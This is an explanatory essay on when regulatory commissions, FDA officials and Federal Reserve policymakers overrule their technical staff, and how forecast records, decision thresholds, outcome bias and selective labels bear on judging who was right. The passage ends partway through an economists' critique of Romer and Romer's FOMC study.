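# When boards and officials overrule their technical staff, and who turns out to be right

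## Who decides and who advises in commissions, the FDA and central banks

When governments regulate drugs, nuclear reactors or interest rates, a staff of career scientists, engineers, lawyers and economists assembles the evidence and usually recommends a course. The decision-maker, such as a commissioner, an agency head or a voting committee, has the legal authority to choose, and the law seldom requires the decision to follow the staff's advice. A decision that departs from a recorded staff recommendation is an override. A commission overrides its engineers if it requires either more or less safety equipment than they proposed.

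On 3 February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Moderna a letter refusing to review its application for a flu vaccine based on messenger RNA. Vinay Prasad, director of the FDA centre that handles vaccines, signed the letter himself, according to CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*. The news outlet STAT reported that he had overruled career scientists who were preparing to start the review. The health department, which oversees the FDA, disputed that account and described a "diverse set of conclusions" among the staff, according to CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application*. Two weeks after the letter the FDA accepted a revised application, and it approved the vaccine on 5 August.

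The approval does not show who was right, because Moderna had changed what it was asking for in the meantime. The dispute was also partly about standards, specifically how good a comparison vaccine a trial must use before the agency should look at the results. Most overrides mix disagreements about facts and standards in this way, which makes it harder to find out whether decision-makers or their staff judge the facts better when they disagree. Much also depends on who holds which power, and this varies considerably between kinds of institution.

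### Three chains of authority

A regulatory commission is led by several members who vote on its decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The NRC's *Commission Direction-Setting and Policymaking Activities* describes the usual process. The staff send the commissioners a written issue paper, called a SECY paper after the Office of the Secretary, and the commissioners decide by majority. The Secretary's office then writes a memorandum to the staff that records the decision, notes any changes to the staff's recommendation, and can set further tasks with due dates. A separate voting record gives each member's vote and views.

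Most of this paperwork becomes public. Staff papers generally come out ten business days after the office issues them, and the memorandum and voting record follow as soon as the commission has finished, unless the matter is sensitive. Outsiders can therefore compare the staff's request with the commission's answer, which is hard to do at many other agencies. But commissioners may also propose a direction to one another in writing before the staff offices become involved, and a decision that starts this way has no staff recommendation to depart from.

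The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, divides the work in much the same way. Its staff investigate and draft the complaint and the order that would remedy the conduct, and the commissioners decide whether there is reason to believe that someone has broken the law. According to the FTC, it has five seats, with seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. But Lima-Strong (2026), reporting in *Transcript* on a Senate hearing in April, counted two commissioners still serving after President Trump had fired the Democratic members the year before.

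The Supreme Court has since upheld that kind of firing. On 29 June 2026 it struck down the rule that a president may remove FTC commissioners only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. A commissioner who votes against the staff may therefore disagree about the evidence or be following the wishes of a president who can fire them, and the vote alone doesn't show which. The Congressional Research Service also lists civil servants' job protections among the matters the ruling could unsettle.

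FDA staff and officials make decisions through a chain of command rather than by vote. Reviewers report to an office director, the office director to the head of a centre, the centre head to the commissioner, and the commissioner to the health secretary. Each level can reverse the one below. The Moderna dispute involved three of these levels. BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad Weathers Personal Controversy, Internal Strife Amid Moderna Imbroglio* recounts, drawing on STAT's reporting, that staff argued against the refusal at a January meeting with Prasad, and that David Kaslow, head of the vaccine office in Prasad's centre, wrote an internal memo opposing it. Kaslow was both a decision-maker over his own reviewers and an adviser to Prasad. At the top of the chain, in December 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, who had been ready to let younger teenagers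 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription.

Advisory committees are outside this chain. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, describe them as independent panels of medical and scientific experts from outside the FDA, joined by patient, community and industry representatives. They usually advise by voting, and the vote does not bind the agency. The agency also decides whether to call a meeting and how to word the question. Kansteiner (2026), in *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot*, reported that an advisory committee was due to consider Moderna's vaccine in June, four months after the refusal.

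An FDA centre director can side with the agency's reviewers against an advisory panel, or with the panel against the reviewers, so going against a panel is different from overruling staff. Researchers who study the panels mostly measure concordance, the share of cases in which the final decision matched the panel's vote. Concordance does not show who was right, because the agency and its advisers can agree every time and both be wrong.

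At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, staff economists at the Board in Washington write a comprehensive forecast before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The document was known for decades as the Greenbook and has been called the Tealbook since 2010. The public can read it only after about five years. The committee consists of the Board's governors and the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, and it decides by vote. The staff give members a forecast and a set of policy options with their likely effects, but they ordinarily do not recommend a decision as a nuclear engineer or a drug reviewer would. The members therefore rarely override the staff in the strict sense, though they can disbelieve the forecast and act on their own view.

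They also publish forecasts of their own, which makes the Fed an unusually good place to compare the two groups. This comparison may not remain possible. When the Fed issued new projections in June 2026, Kevin Warsh, who had become chairman the month before, declined to submit any. According to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026), he also set up five task forces, on subjects including the data the Fed relies on and how it communicates, and warned against reading too much into projections that may not continue for long. Fed governors still have protection against removal without cause, which FTC commissioners have lost. The Court upheld it on the day of the Slaughter ruling, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

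### How lay is "lay"?

A "lay" decision-maker holds power by appointment or election and is not one of the analysts who did the work. Such a person may know the subject very well, so only some of these disputes are between experts and amateurs.

Several nuclear commissioners have been specialists. George Apostolakis, who served from 2010 to 2014, had been a professor at MIT, where he worked on probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor. The heads of the FDA's drug and vaccine centres have usually been physicians, and Prasad had been a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen were all economists before they chaired the Fed. Jerome Powell and Warsh both trained as lawyers. Powell spent years in investment banking and private equity, while Warsh worked at Morgan Stanley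 and had already served as a Fed governor.

The backgrounds of FTC commissioners and nominees can vary widely. Mark Meador, one of the agency's two remaining commissioners in April 2026, had earlier worked in its Bureau of Competition, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meador Confirmed as FTC Commissioner*. In January 2026 the president nominated David MacNeil, the founder of WeatherTech, which makes car floor mats, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from the funeral industry association ICCFA.

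An override is likely to mean something different when the official is an expert. A former antitrust litigator who rejects a staff memo on a merger may have seen a dozen similar mergers, but has almost never spent the preceding year on this one. These disagreements are typically between officials who know the field in general and staff who know the particular case in detail, and which group predicts better is an empirical question. The answer can also change over time within one institution. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, raise the possibility that the FOMC's own forecasts became more useful as more economists and professional forecasters joined it. They add that rate-setters in many other countries are less likely than American ones to be experts.

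### Two ways to divide the work

Two different ideas of what a decision-maker is for underlie the organisation charts. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson stated the first clearly in a 1999 paper on inflation targeting, which Romer and Romer take as their starting point. In his division of labour, the staff estimate what will happen under each available policy, and the policymakers accept those estimates as given and judge which of the predicted outcomes the public should prefer.

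In symbols, the staff supply only the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o that might follow an action a, and the policymakers supply only the value U(o) of each outcome. The right action is the one with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes.

Alternatively, decision-makers also contribute to P. They adjust the staff's numbers using their own information about how the world is going and how it will respond, and then choose.

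An override means something different under each arrangement. Suppose that reviewers put the chance that a new drug causes serious liver damage in some patients at 5%, and recommend against approval. The centre director accepts the 5% but approves the drug anyway because the patients have no other treatment. They disagree about the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which the drug should be rejected. If liver damage does appear, the director was not mistaken about the facts, having accepted that it might. Suppose instead that the director approves the drug because they think the chance is closer to 1%. This is a factual claim and can be wrong. One drug cannot show whether the director is right, but a long run of such judgments would reveal the director's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

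Svensson's division is attractive because staff estimates draw on far more labour than any committee member can put in. Romer and Romer describe the Fed's forecast as the work of hundreds of highly trained professionals. The case for letting decision-makers adjust the estimates is that they may know things the staff do not. In the years Romer and Romer studied, FOMC members could revise their forecasts after the meeting, which gave them up to two weeks of extra data, and they were freer than the staff in what they could assume about future policy. Estimates may also be less free of values than Svensson's division requires. An analyst who dreads a particular disaster can overestimate its probability without noticing, and whoever draws up the list of options has already ruled some out.

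Romer and Romer argue that first principles cannot decide between the two arrangements. The answer depends on the relative skill of the two groups, so it may differ between countries and periods. Romer and Romer have little doubt about what American rate-setters do. Members spend a large part of each meeting giving their personal views of the economic outlook in turn. Much of the policy debate is about what an action would cause, and less of it is about whether the result would be desirable.

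Regulators seldom say whether they are overruling staff on the facts or on how much evidence to require, and their stated reasons often mix the two. In the Moderna case, everyone agreed that the trial had compared the new vaccine with a standard-dose flu shot, including in people over 65, for whom a high-dose shot was recommended. The FDA had earlier told the company that it preferred the high-dose comparison but would accept the other. A senior official defended the refusal as a matter of ethics. This sounds like a dispute about how much evidence to require, but it is closely related to the factual question of how well the new vaccine would do against the high-dose shot.

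### How a dispute ends

Commissions usually decide by vote, and the staff then carry out the majority's decision. Empty seats can complicate this by leading to tied votes. The August 2026 edition of the NRC's commission procedures (NRC, 2026) has an appendix on resolving a 2–2 vote, as well as rules on motions to reconsider a decision and on the return or withdrawal of staff papers. Staff who still object can use a formal dissent channel. At the NRC, this means the non-concurrence and differing professional opinion processes, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wants the agency to scale both to the safety significance of the issue.

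When one person decides, the dispute tends to end in a signed document, either a memo explaining why the official disagrees with the reviewers or just the letter to the company. The memo is much more useful for judging the override later, because it may state what the official believed and expected.

A decision-maker can also send the question back and ask for more analysis. This outcome is the hardest to classify, because the staff may have missed something or the decision-maker may want to refuse without giving a reason. An outside party that loses can also sue. Courts generally ask whether the agency followed the law and gave coherent reasons, and judges try to avoid ruling on which scientist had the better argument, so a defeat in court is weak evidence that the decision-maker had the facts wrong.

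Finally, the decision-maker may retreat. According to CIDRAP's *Double-reverse*, Moderna's second application asked for full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, with a further study in older adults after the vaccine reached the market. This was not the initial position of either the reviewers who wanted to accept the original application for review or the director who refused it. ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026) adds that the company will collect data this winter on how its vaccine performs against the high-dose shot.

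That comparison bears on what the two sides were arguing about. If the refusal had stood, Americans would not be receiving the vaccine this winter, and its use there would produce no such data. This is one-sided feedback, in which people can observe the outcome of only one of the two possible decisions, and far more often for a drug an agency approves than for one it rejects. Other countries can sometimes provide the missing evidence. When Moderna (2026) announced the refusal, it pointed out that regulators in the European Union, Canada and Australia had already accepted the same vaccine for review.

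## What would show that one side was right

If a decision-maker and the staff agree on the probability of some harm but disagree about what to do, nothing that happens later can show which of them had the facts right, because they agreed on the facts. A simple model used by weather forecasters makes this precise. It dates back to Ångström in 1922, according to *Predictability and economic value*. Someone can pay C now to prevent a possible loss L. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is worthwhile when p × L exceeds C or, as Palmer and Richardson (2014) put it in *Decisions, decisions…!*, when p exceeds C/L. That ratio is the decision threshold.

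Suppose an accident at a plant would cost $1 billion and a safety device that prevents it costs $20 million. The device is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 2%, so it looks worth buying if the staff and the board both put the chance at 3%. But a board member who values the loss at $500 million, perhaps because they care less about contaminated land, would buy the device only if the chance were above 4%. That member can vote against it without disputing the staff's estimate of the risk.

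The model's 2% threshold applies only if the device prevents every accident. If it would prevent only half of them, the threshold doubles to 4%. So a board can accept the staff's p and still be making a factual claim, about how well the device works, that could turn out to be wrong.

### Can staff supply only the facts?

In the 1950s, philosophers argued about whether scientists can leave it to other people to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner held that they can't, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, and should only assign them probabilities. In his example, the same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might justify injecting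 pet monkeys but not children, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot serve both the vet and the physician. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. One was Rudner's objection that a scientist who settles on a probability is accepting the hypothesis that this probability is right. Jeffrey took the objection seriously but denied that it rescued Rudner's position.

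Something like Rudner's objection comes up in regulation. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study that Congress ordered, recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it also found that the assessment itself involves choices that the data do not settle, such as which mathematical model to use to estimate the effects of a low dose from those of a high one. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation.

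A staff estimate of 3% may have some caution built into it. A board that lowers the figure to 1% could be disputing the evidence or just removing that caution. The two look the same unless somebody wrote down how the staff arrived at 3%.

### How little one outcome proves

Now suppose everyone accepts the 2% threshold and disagrees only about the chance of an accident, which the staff put at 3% and the board at 1%. The board rejects the device the staff recommended, and the plant runs without it. If the staff are right, the board's decision costs $10 million on average, because it saves $20 million but accepts an expected loss of $30 million. If the board is right, buying the device would have wasted $10 million on average.

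Most likely there will be no accident. The board gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the staff gave it 97%, so it favours the board by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02 to 1. An observer who began with no opinion about which side was right should then be about 50.5% confident in the board. An accident would favour the staff by 3 to 1, and the same observer should then be 75% confident in the staff, which leaves one chance in four that the board's estimate was correct. It takes about 54 outcomes without an accident to offset the evidence from one accident.

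The number of cases needed to settle the question can be found by adding the logarithms of these ratios. If the staff are right, each case contributes on average 0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0, so the expected total reaches that level after about 230 independent cases. If the board is right, it takes about 325. At a 3% risk, 230 cases would include about seven accidents, costing $7 billion, while devices for all 230 would have cost $4.6 billion.

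Few institutions have 230 overrides of the same kind to examine, and the cases they do have are often not independent. If a commission licenses thirty reactors based on one model of how pipes crack, an error in that model could affect all thirty decisions, so they are closer to one case than to thirty.

Bigger disagreements about more common events are much easier to settle. If the staff say 60% and the board says 20%, eight or nine cases are enough to reach the same odds. This is a reason to expect clearer evidence from the records of economic forecasters, who make predictions every few weeks and soon see the results, than from the history of nuclear accidents.

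### Scoring a long run of forecasts

With enough recorded forecasts, an observer can check the staff's calibration by counting how often the event happened across all the cases in which they said "about 20%". If it happened in 19 or 22 cases out of 100, the staff are well calibrated at that level. If it happened in 45, they are underestimating the risk.

A reviewer can be well calibrated without much skill. If one approved drug in ten runs into serious trouble, a reviewer who answers 10% every time will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell riskier drugs from safer ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell them apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one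 who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the example of the safety device, a quiet outcome gives the staff a score of 0.0009 and the board 0.0001, while an accident gives them 0.94 and 0.98. If the true risk is 3%, the staff would average 0.0291 over a very long run and the board 0.0295. Lower is better, so the score ranks them correctly, but chance will hide a difference that small for a long time.

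Palmer and Richardson describe a result from the meteorologist Allan Murphy that helps to explain why the gap is so small. When the Brier score is rescaled against a forecaster who knows only how often the event usually happens, it equals the economic value of the forecasts averaged over users with every possible threshold from 0 to 1. A regulator with a threshold of 2% is one of those users. Whether the forecast is 1% or 3% changes the decision only for users whose thresholds fall between those two numbers, so the disagreement gets very little weight in the average, even if it is the only one that matters to this regulator.

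Palmer and Richardson also compared two kinds of forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for days with more than 5 millimetres of rain in summer 2014. One was a single detailed forecast that either predicted the rain or didn't. The other used many runs of the model to give a probability. For users with very high or very low thresholds, the single forecast was less useful than knowing how often it rains that much. A staff memo that concludes "safe" or "not safe" probably has the same weakness, because an official whose threshold differs from the one the staff assumed can't recover the probability from it.

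A low threshold also makes good staff look like alarmists. If they recommend protection whenever the risk is 3%, and their estimates are perfectly calibrated, the harm will not occur in about 97 of 100 cases. An official who remembers the last dozen warnings may conclude that the staff always exaggerate.

### Judging decisions after the fact

People tend to rate a decision as better when it turned out well, even if luck made the difference. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty University of Pennsylvania students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician chooses a heart operation that would add five years to the patient's life expectancy but kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told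 the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told it had failed, although in both versions they knew everything the physician had known. Participants tended to say no when asked whether outcomes ought to count.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The outcome had a large effect on ratings, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not affect the rating.

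Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, which affects how people judge an outcome's probability. Baron and Hershey cite a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a story had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who did not, even when he asked them to guess what the uninformed group would say. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two biases as independent, so correcting for one would leave the other in place. After an accident, people are therefore likely to remember the staff's 3% estimate as closer to a prediction that it would happen, and also to think worse of the board for reasons unrelated to the probability.

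Learning from outcomes is not always a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that if an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the risk was visible beforehand. Outcomes over a series of similar decisions also teach people about probabilities, as drawing cards teaches them about an unfamiliar deck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that using outcomes as a direct measure of how good a decision was is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. The paper also considers asking experts what the right choice would have been, but finds this alternative costly and sensitive to which experts one asks.

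The cases that get studied are also skewed toward disasters. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that worked. Imagine 1,000 decisions like the one about the safety device, in which the staff warned of a 3% risk and the board went ahead anyway. If the board was right that the risk was 1%, there will be about ten accidents, and an investigator will find a staff memo warning of each one. If the staff were right, there will be about thirty accidents and thirty such memos. Someone who reads only the inquiry reports will reach the same conclusion either way. To tell which estimate was right, they would also need to know how many of these decisions led to no accident, and usually nobody has counted those.

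The opposite mistake leaves even less evidence. If a board insists on a device that the staff thought unnecessary, and the device prevents an accident, there is no accident to investigate. Case histories will therefore overrepresent correct staff warnings relative to correct board worries.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

One-sided feedback makes this worse, because for many overrides the relevant outcome never occurs. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender he once advised. The company wanted to know whether a computer model would judge loan applications better than its loan officers. It could check repayment when an officer had approved a loan the model would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan the model would have approved, because no loan was made. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

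Like the lender's model, technical staff recommend and somebody else decides. Most observable outcomes follow approvals, so a record of drug decisions can show that officials were too lax but hardly ever that they were too strict. With safety equipment, the informative cases are instead those in which the commission declined to require it.

The staff's overall accuracy can then only be estimated within a range. D'Amour discusses a result of Ben-Michael and colleagues which implies that the width of this range is proportional to the share of cases that the decision-maker refused and the adviser would have approved, when there is only one set of decisions to learn from. The missing outcomes matter little if that share is small, but if most disagreements are of that kind, the record gives almost no evidence about who was right, however many years it covers.

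*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences between decision-makers to recover some of the missing outcomes. A lenient official approves cases that a strict one would have refused, so the lenient official's record shows how some of those cases turned out. Studies of judges' bail decisions rely on the same idea. The method needs many officials deciding similar cases, so it doesn't work for a five-member commission that votes on everything together. The decision-maker may also have seen something that the file doesn't contain, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. In that case, researchers can often only put bounds on the answer, unless they assume that the file records everything that mattered.

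The people involved may also draw the wrong lessons. *Why Don't They Learn*, a commentary on hiring, points out that managers hear nothing more about the candidates they turned down and probably assume they were right to reject them, which adds many apparent successes to their experience. In the experiments behind *Constructivist Coding*, however, people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse afterwards, and they seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task. That was a simple laboratory task, and a regulator deciding on the first drug of its kind seems unlikely to know enough to do the same.

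### When the less accurate judge still helps

Even if the staff turned out to be the better forecasters, it would not follow that the board has nothing to contribute. Two imperfect forecasts can be better together than either one alone if their errors differ. Bates and Granger worked out the best way to combine a pair of forecasts in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, set out the formula. Let s and b be the standard deviations of the staff's and the board's errors, which measure how far off each of them typically is, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If neither forecast is biased, the weight to put on the board's forecast is

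w = (s² − r·s·b) / (s² + b² − 2·r·s·b)

and the staff's forecast gets the remaining 1 − w.

Suppose the board's errors are typically 30% larger than the staff's (s = 1, b = 1.3) and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. The best weight on the board's forecast, w, is then about 0.25. If the staff forecast unemployment of 5% and the board forecasts 6%, the best estimate is 5.25%. This combined forecast has about 9% less error variance than the staff's alone, so the board's forecast is useful even though it is less accurate.

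If r is 0.8, w is about −0.07 and the best estimate is 4.93%, which is further from the board's forecast than the staff's own figure is. Radchenko and colleagues explain that when the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and the board misses by more, the gap between them is a clue to which way the staff are wrong. The board's weight turns negative once r exceeds s/b, which is about 0.77 here. When r equals s/b, the board's forecast deserves no weight. This would happen, for example, if the board added random noise to the staff's number.

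The negative weight reduces the error variance by only about 0.3% in this example, which is too small a gain for anyone to pursue in practice. Radchenko and colleagues note that small mistakes in estimating r or b change such weights a great deal and that forecasters normally set them to zero, but argue that zero is not always the best cut-off.

The usefulness of a less accurate board depends heavily on how independent its errors are of the staff's. J. Scott Armstrong writes in *Combining Forecasts* that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, concludes that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much when they rest on highly overlapping information. This is a worry with boards, since most of what commissioners know about a particular case comes from the staff's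 papers. But a commissioner who has spent the month talking to plant managers may be worth listening to even if the engineers are better judges overall.

Estimating the weights is a separate problem. According to Wang and colleagues, simple averages often beat sophisticated weighting schemes that should in theory be better, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, looks for an explanation in forecasters' need to estimate the weights from data. But a simple average is not a safe default for a board and its staff. In the example above, an equal average of the two forecasts barely improves on the staff's forecast alone at r = 0.5, and has about 19% higher error variance at r = 0.8. Romer and Romer's work on the Federal Reserve in effect estimates the weights from the historical record.

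Officials can sometimes improve on the staff's forecast without having a rival one. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) returns to Bates and Granger's original example and finds that the combined forecast's errors were correlated over time, so past errors helped to predict the next one. Correcting for this can improve accuracy by more than combining the forecasts did. A committee member who notices that the staff have underestimated inflation for a year, and adjusts for it, may improve the forecast while knowing very little economics.

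None of this gives a less accurate board much reason to replace the staff's forecast with its own. Doing so means setting w to 1, which is right under the formula only when the staff's forecast adds nothing to the board's. With a weight of 0.25 on the board's forecast, its 1% and the staff's 3% combine to 2.5%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the plant should get the device. If the staff had said 2.2%, the combined figure would be 1.9% and the board would be right to refuse. (The formula is only a rough guide for probabilities of rare events.) By this reasoning, a board that knows it is the weaker forecaster should mostly override the staff on close calls. If it overrides them when their forecast is far from the threshold, it is either claiming to know much more than they do or using a different threshold.

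### What to ask about an override

Anyone judging an override should start with what each side predicted, such as a probability, an inflation forecast or a claim that patients would suffer a certain side effect. If the two sides predicted the same thing, the dispute was about values and the outcome can't settle it.

It also matters whether someone recorded the prediction before the outcome was known. A dated memo or published voting record is much better evidence than an interview given after the accident, when hindsight may have distorted people's memories.

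Finally, it matters whether the outcome of the other choice was visible anywhere, either in another country or because a later commission reversed the decision. If it wasn't, the direction of the override determines whether any outcome could have counted against the people who made it.

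## Forecasts by Federal Reserve policymakers compared with their staff's

One-sided feedback hides much of the evidence on drugs and loans, but it is a minor problem in the Federal Reserve's forecast record because the government publishes inflation figures whether policymakers raise or cut interest rates.

Romer and Romer compared the policymakers' forecasts with the staff's for 1979 to 2001. From July 1979, the Fed's February and July reports to Congress included FOMC members' forecasts of inflation, unemployment and real economic growth. The February forecasts were for the current year and the July ones were for the current year and the next, giving 68 forecasts of each variable. The Fed usually dropped the three highest and three lowest individual forecasts and published the range of the rest, and the Romers used the midpoint of that range.

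The members had the staff's forecast, the Greenbook, when they wrote their own. Any of them could have copied its numbers, so a gap between the two forecasts reflects a choice to disagree with the staff about the facts. These gaps are the closest thing the Fed has to a regular record of overrides. The record is imperfect because the midpoint of the members' forecasts is not any one member's forecast, and some of the Reserve Bank presidents who contributed to it had no vote on interest rates that year.

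### How much weight the committee's forecast deserved

The Romers estimated this equation:

X = a + bS + cP + e

Here X is the figure the government later reported, S is the staff's forecast, P is the policymakers' forecast, and e is the part of X the other terms don't explain. The estimates of a, b and c are the values that would have predicted X best over the whole period, so b and c work like the combination weights in the previous section. The Romers were mainly interested in c. If c is positive, then for a given staff forecast, inflation tended to be higher when the FOMC had forecast higher inflation. If the members had made full use of the staff's work, b would be 0 and c would be 1, because their forecast would already contain everything useful in the staff's.

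| | Inflation | Unemployment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on staff forecast, 1979–2001 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Weight on FOMC forecast, 1979–2001 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.63 |
| Weight on staff forecast, 1979–1990 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 0.86 |
| Weight on FOMC forecast, 1979–1990 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −0.03 |
| Weight on staff forecast, 1991–2001 | 0.84 | 0.51 | −0.81 |
| Weight on FOMC forecast, 1991–2001 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 1.74 |
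| Mean squared error, staff | 0.71 | 0.54 | 2.10 |
| Mean squared error, FOMC | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.99 |

Over the whole period, someone who had both forecasts would have predicted inflation and unemployment best by ignoring the FOMC's. If the committee had raised its inflation forecast by one percentage point while the staff's stayed the same, the best prediction of inflation would have fallen by 0.1 points. For growth, the committee's forecast had the larger weight in the best prediction, but the estimates are too imprecise for either weight to be clearly different from zero.

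The inflation estimate is also imprecise. The FOMC's weight of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.37, so the data are compatible with a true weight of 0.25, the right weight for the less accurate board in the earlier example. The Romers' second estimate, which allows for larger errors in longer-range forecasts and for overlap between successive forecasts, is −0.38 with a standard error of 0.25. That is much harder to reconcile with the committee's forecasts adding useful information.

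The staff's inflation forecasts typically missed by about 0.84 percentage points and those of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) by 0.94, measured by root mean squared error. This gap is statistically significant, but the differences for unemployment and growth are not. Both groups overestimated inflation on average, the FOMC by 0.38 points and the staff by 0.25.

The Romers split the record at the start of 1991. In the earlier half, the FOMC's forecasts contained nothing useful on any of the three variables. In the later half, its growth forecasts were clearly informative, with a weight of 1.74, about two and a half standard errors from zero, and its unemployment forecasts may also have been informative. The results for inflation changed little. This pattern fits the Romers' suggestion that the committee improved as more economists joined it, but the later half has only 33 forecasts,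 and one forecast can matter a lot in samples this small. When the Romers dropped the committee's July 1981 forecast for 1982, the full-period growth results moved strongly in the committee's favour.

Few forecasters could beat the Greenbook in those years. In a 2000 paper, the Romers had found that prominent commercial forecasts also deserved little or negative weight when combined with it. But FOMC members, unlike the commercial forecasters, had seen the Greenbook, and the Romers conclude that the members were degrading information they already had.

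### Three meetings where the gap was large

The FOMC's bad forecasts would do little harm if it did not act on them. To find out whether it did, the Romers used a series of monetary policy "shocks" they had built in 2004. They had read the Fed's records to find the interest-rate change that policymakers intended at each meeting, and estimated how the committee usually responded to the staff's forecasts. The shock is the part of the intended change that this usual response does not explain.

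From 1979 to 1996, when the FOMC forecast one point more inflation than the staff, it tended to set rates about 0.3 points higher than usual. When it forecast one point more unemployment, it tended to set them about 0.5 points lower. Both effects are in the expected direction, but each estimate is only about one and a half to two standard errors from zero, and the inflation gap explains just 7% of the variation in the shocks. The two inflation forecasts typically differed by only 0.28 points, which by these estimates would have moved interest rates by less than 0.1 points. The Fed now usually changes rates in steps of 0.25 points.

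The Romers therefore read the transcripts of three meetings where the gap between the committee's and the staff's inflation forecasts was especially large and the committee had moved rates in the direction the gap implied. In July 1979 the committee expected much more inflation than the staff did. Governor Henry Wallich thought "we may be underestimating inflation" and wanted room to raise rates if the dollar fell. Another participant, Mayo, called the staff's forecast reasonable but was more pessimistic about both growth and inflation, and wanted to keep rates at their fairly high level. The committee kept policy tight although unemployment was high and members feared a recession. Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast.

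In February 1982 the committee again expected much more inflation than the staff and raised rates, and inflation again turned out closer to the staff's forecast. But the Romers do not think the disagreement drove the decision. The money supply had grown enormously the month before, and the members spent much of the meeting discussing what would happen to velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. They seem to have raised rates to keep money growth within their targets.

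The clearest case of members acting on their own forecast is February 1991, during a recession. One member after another said the staff were too optimistic about growth, and so predicted lower inflation than the staff did. Greenspan had been looking at companies' prices and talking to people in business, and he thought "the inflation forecast is too high". He concluded that rates might have to come down further as insurance. This time inflation was closer to the committee's forecast than to the staff's.

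Three meetings are too few to establish who forecasts better, and the Romers chose them because the members' and staff's forecasts were far apart. The meetings do show that members sometimes rejected the staff's forecast on the facts and set policy accordingly. A less accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean the policy was wrong. In July 1979 the committee expected too much inflation, but many economists think the Fed was too lenient on inflation in the 1970s, so keeping rates up may have been a good decision even though the staff's forecast was better.

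A committee that raises rates because it fears inflation may prevent the inflation it predicted and then look like a poor forecaster. This probably explains only a little of the Romers' result, because members knew what they intended to do when they wrote their forecasts, and interest rates usually take a year or more to have much effect on inflation.

The Romers recommended something close to Svensson's division of labour, in which the committee would choose among the staff's options without debating the predictions. This was a large reform to base on a gap in one of three variables, and other economists soon objected.

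### Can the data separate two such similar forecasts?

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, criticised the Romers' use of ordinary least squares to weight the staff's forecasts against the FOMC's. The correlation between the two sets of forecasts was 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. The committee's forecast also depends partly on judgement that nobody could reproduce from a model. They treat that part as measurement error, which makes the weights from ordinary least squares unreliable.

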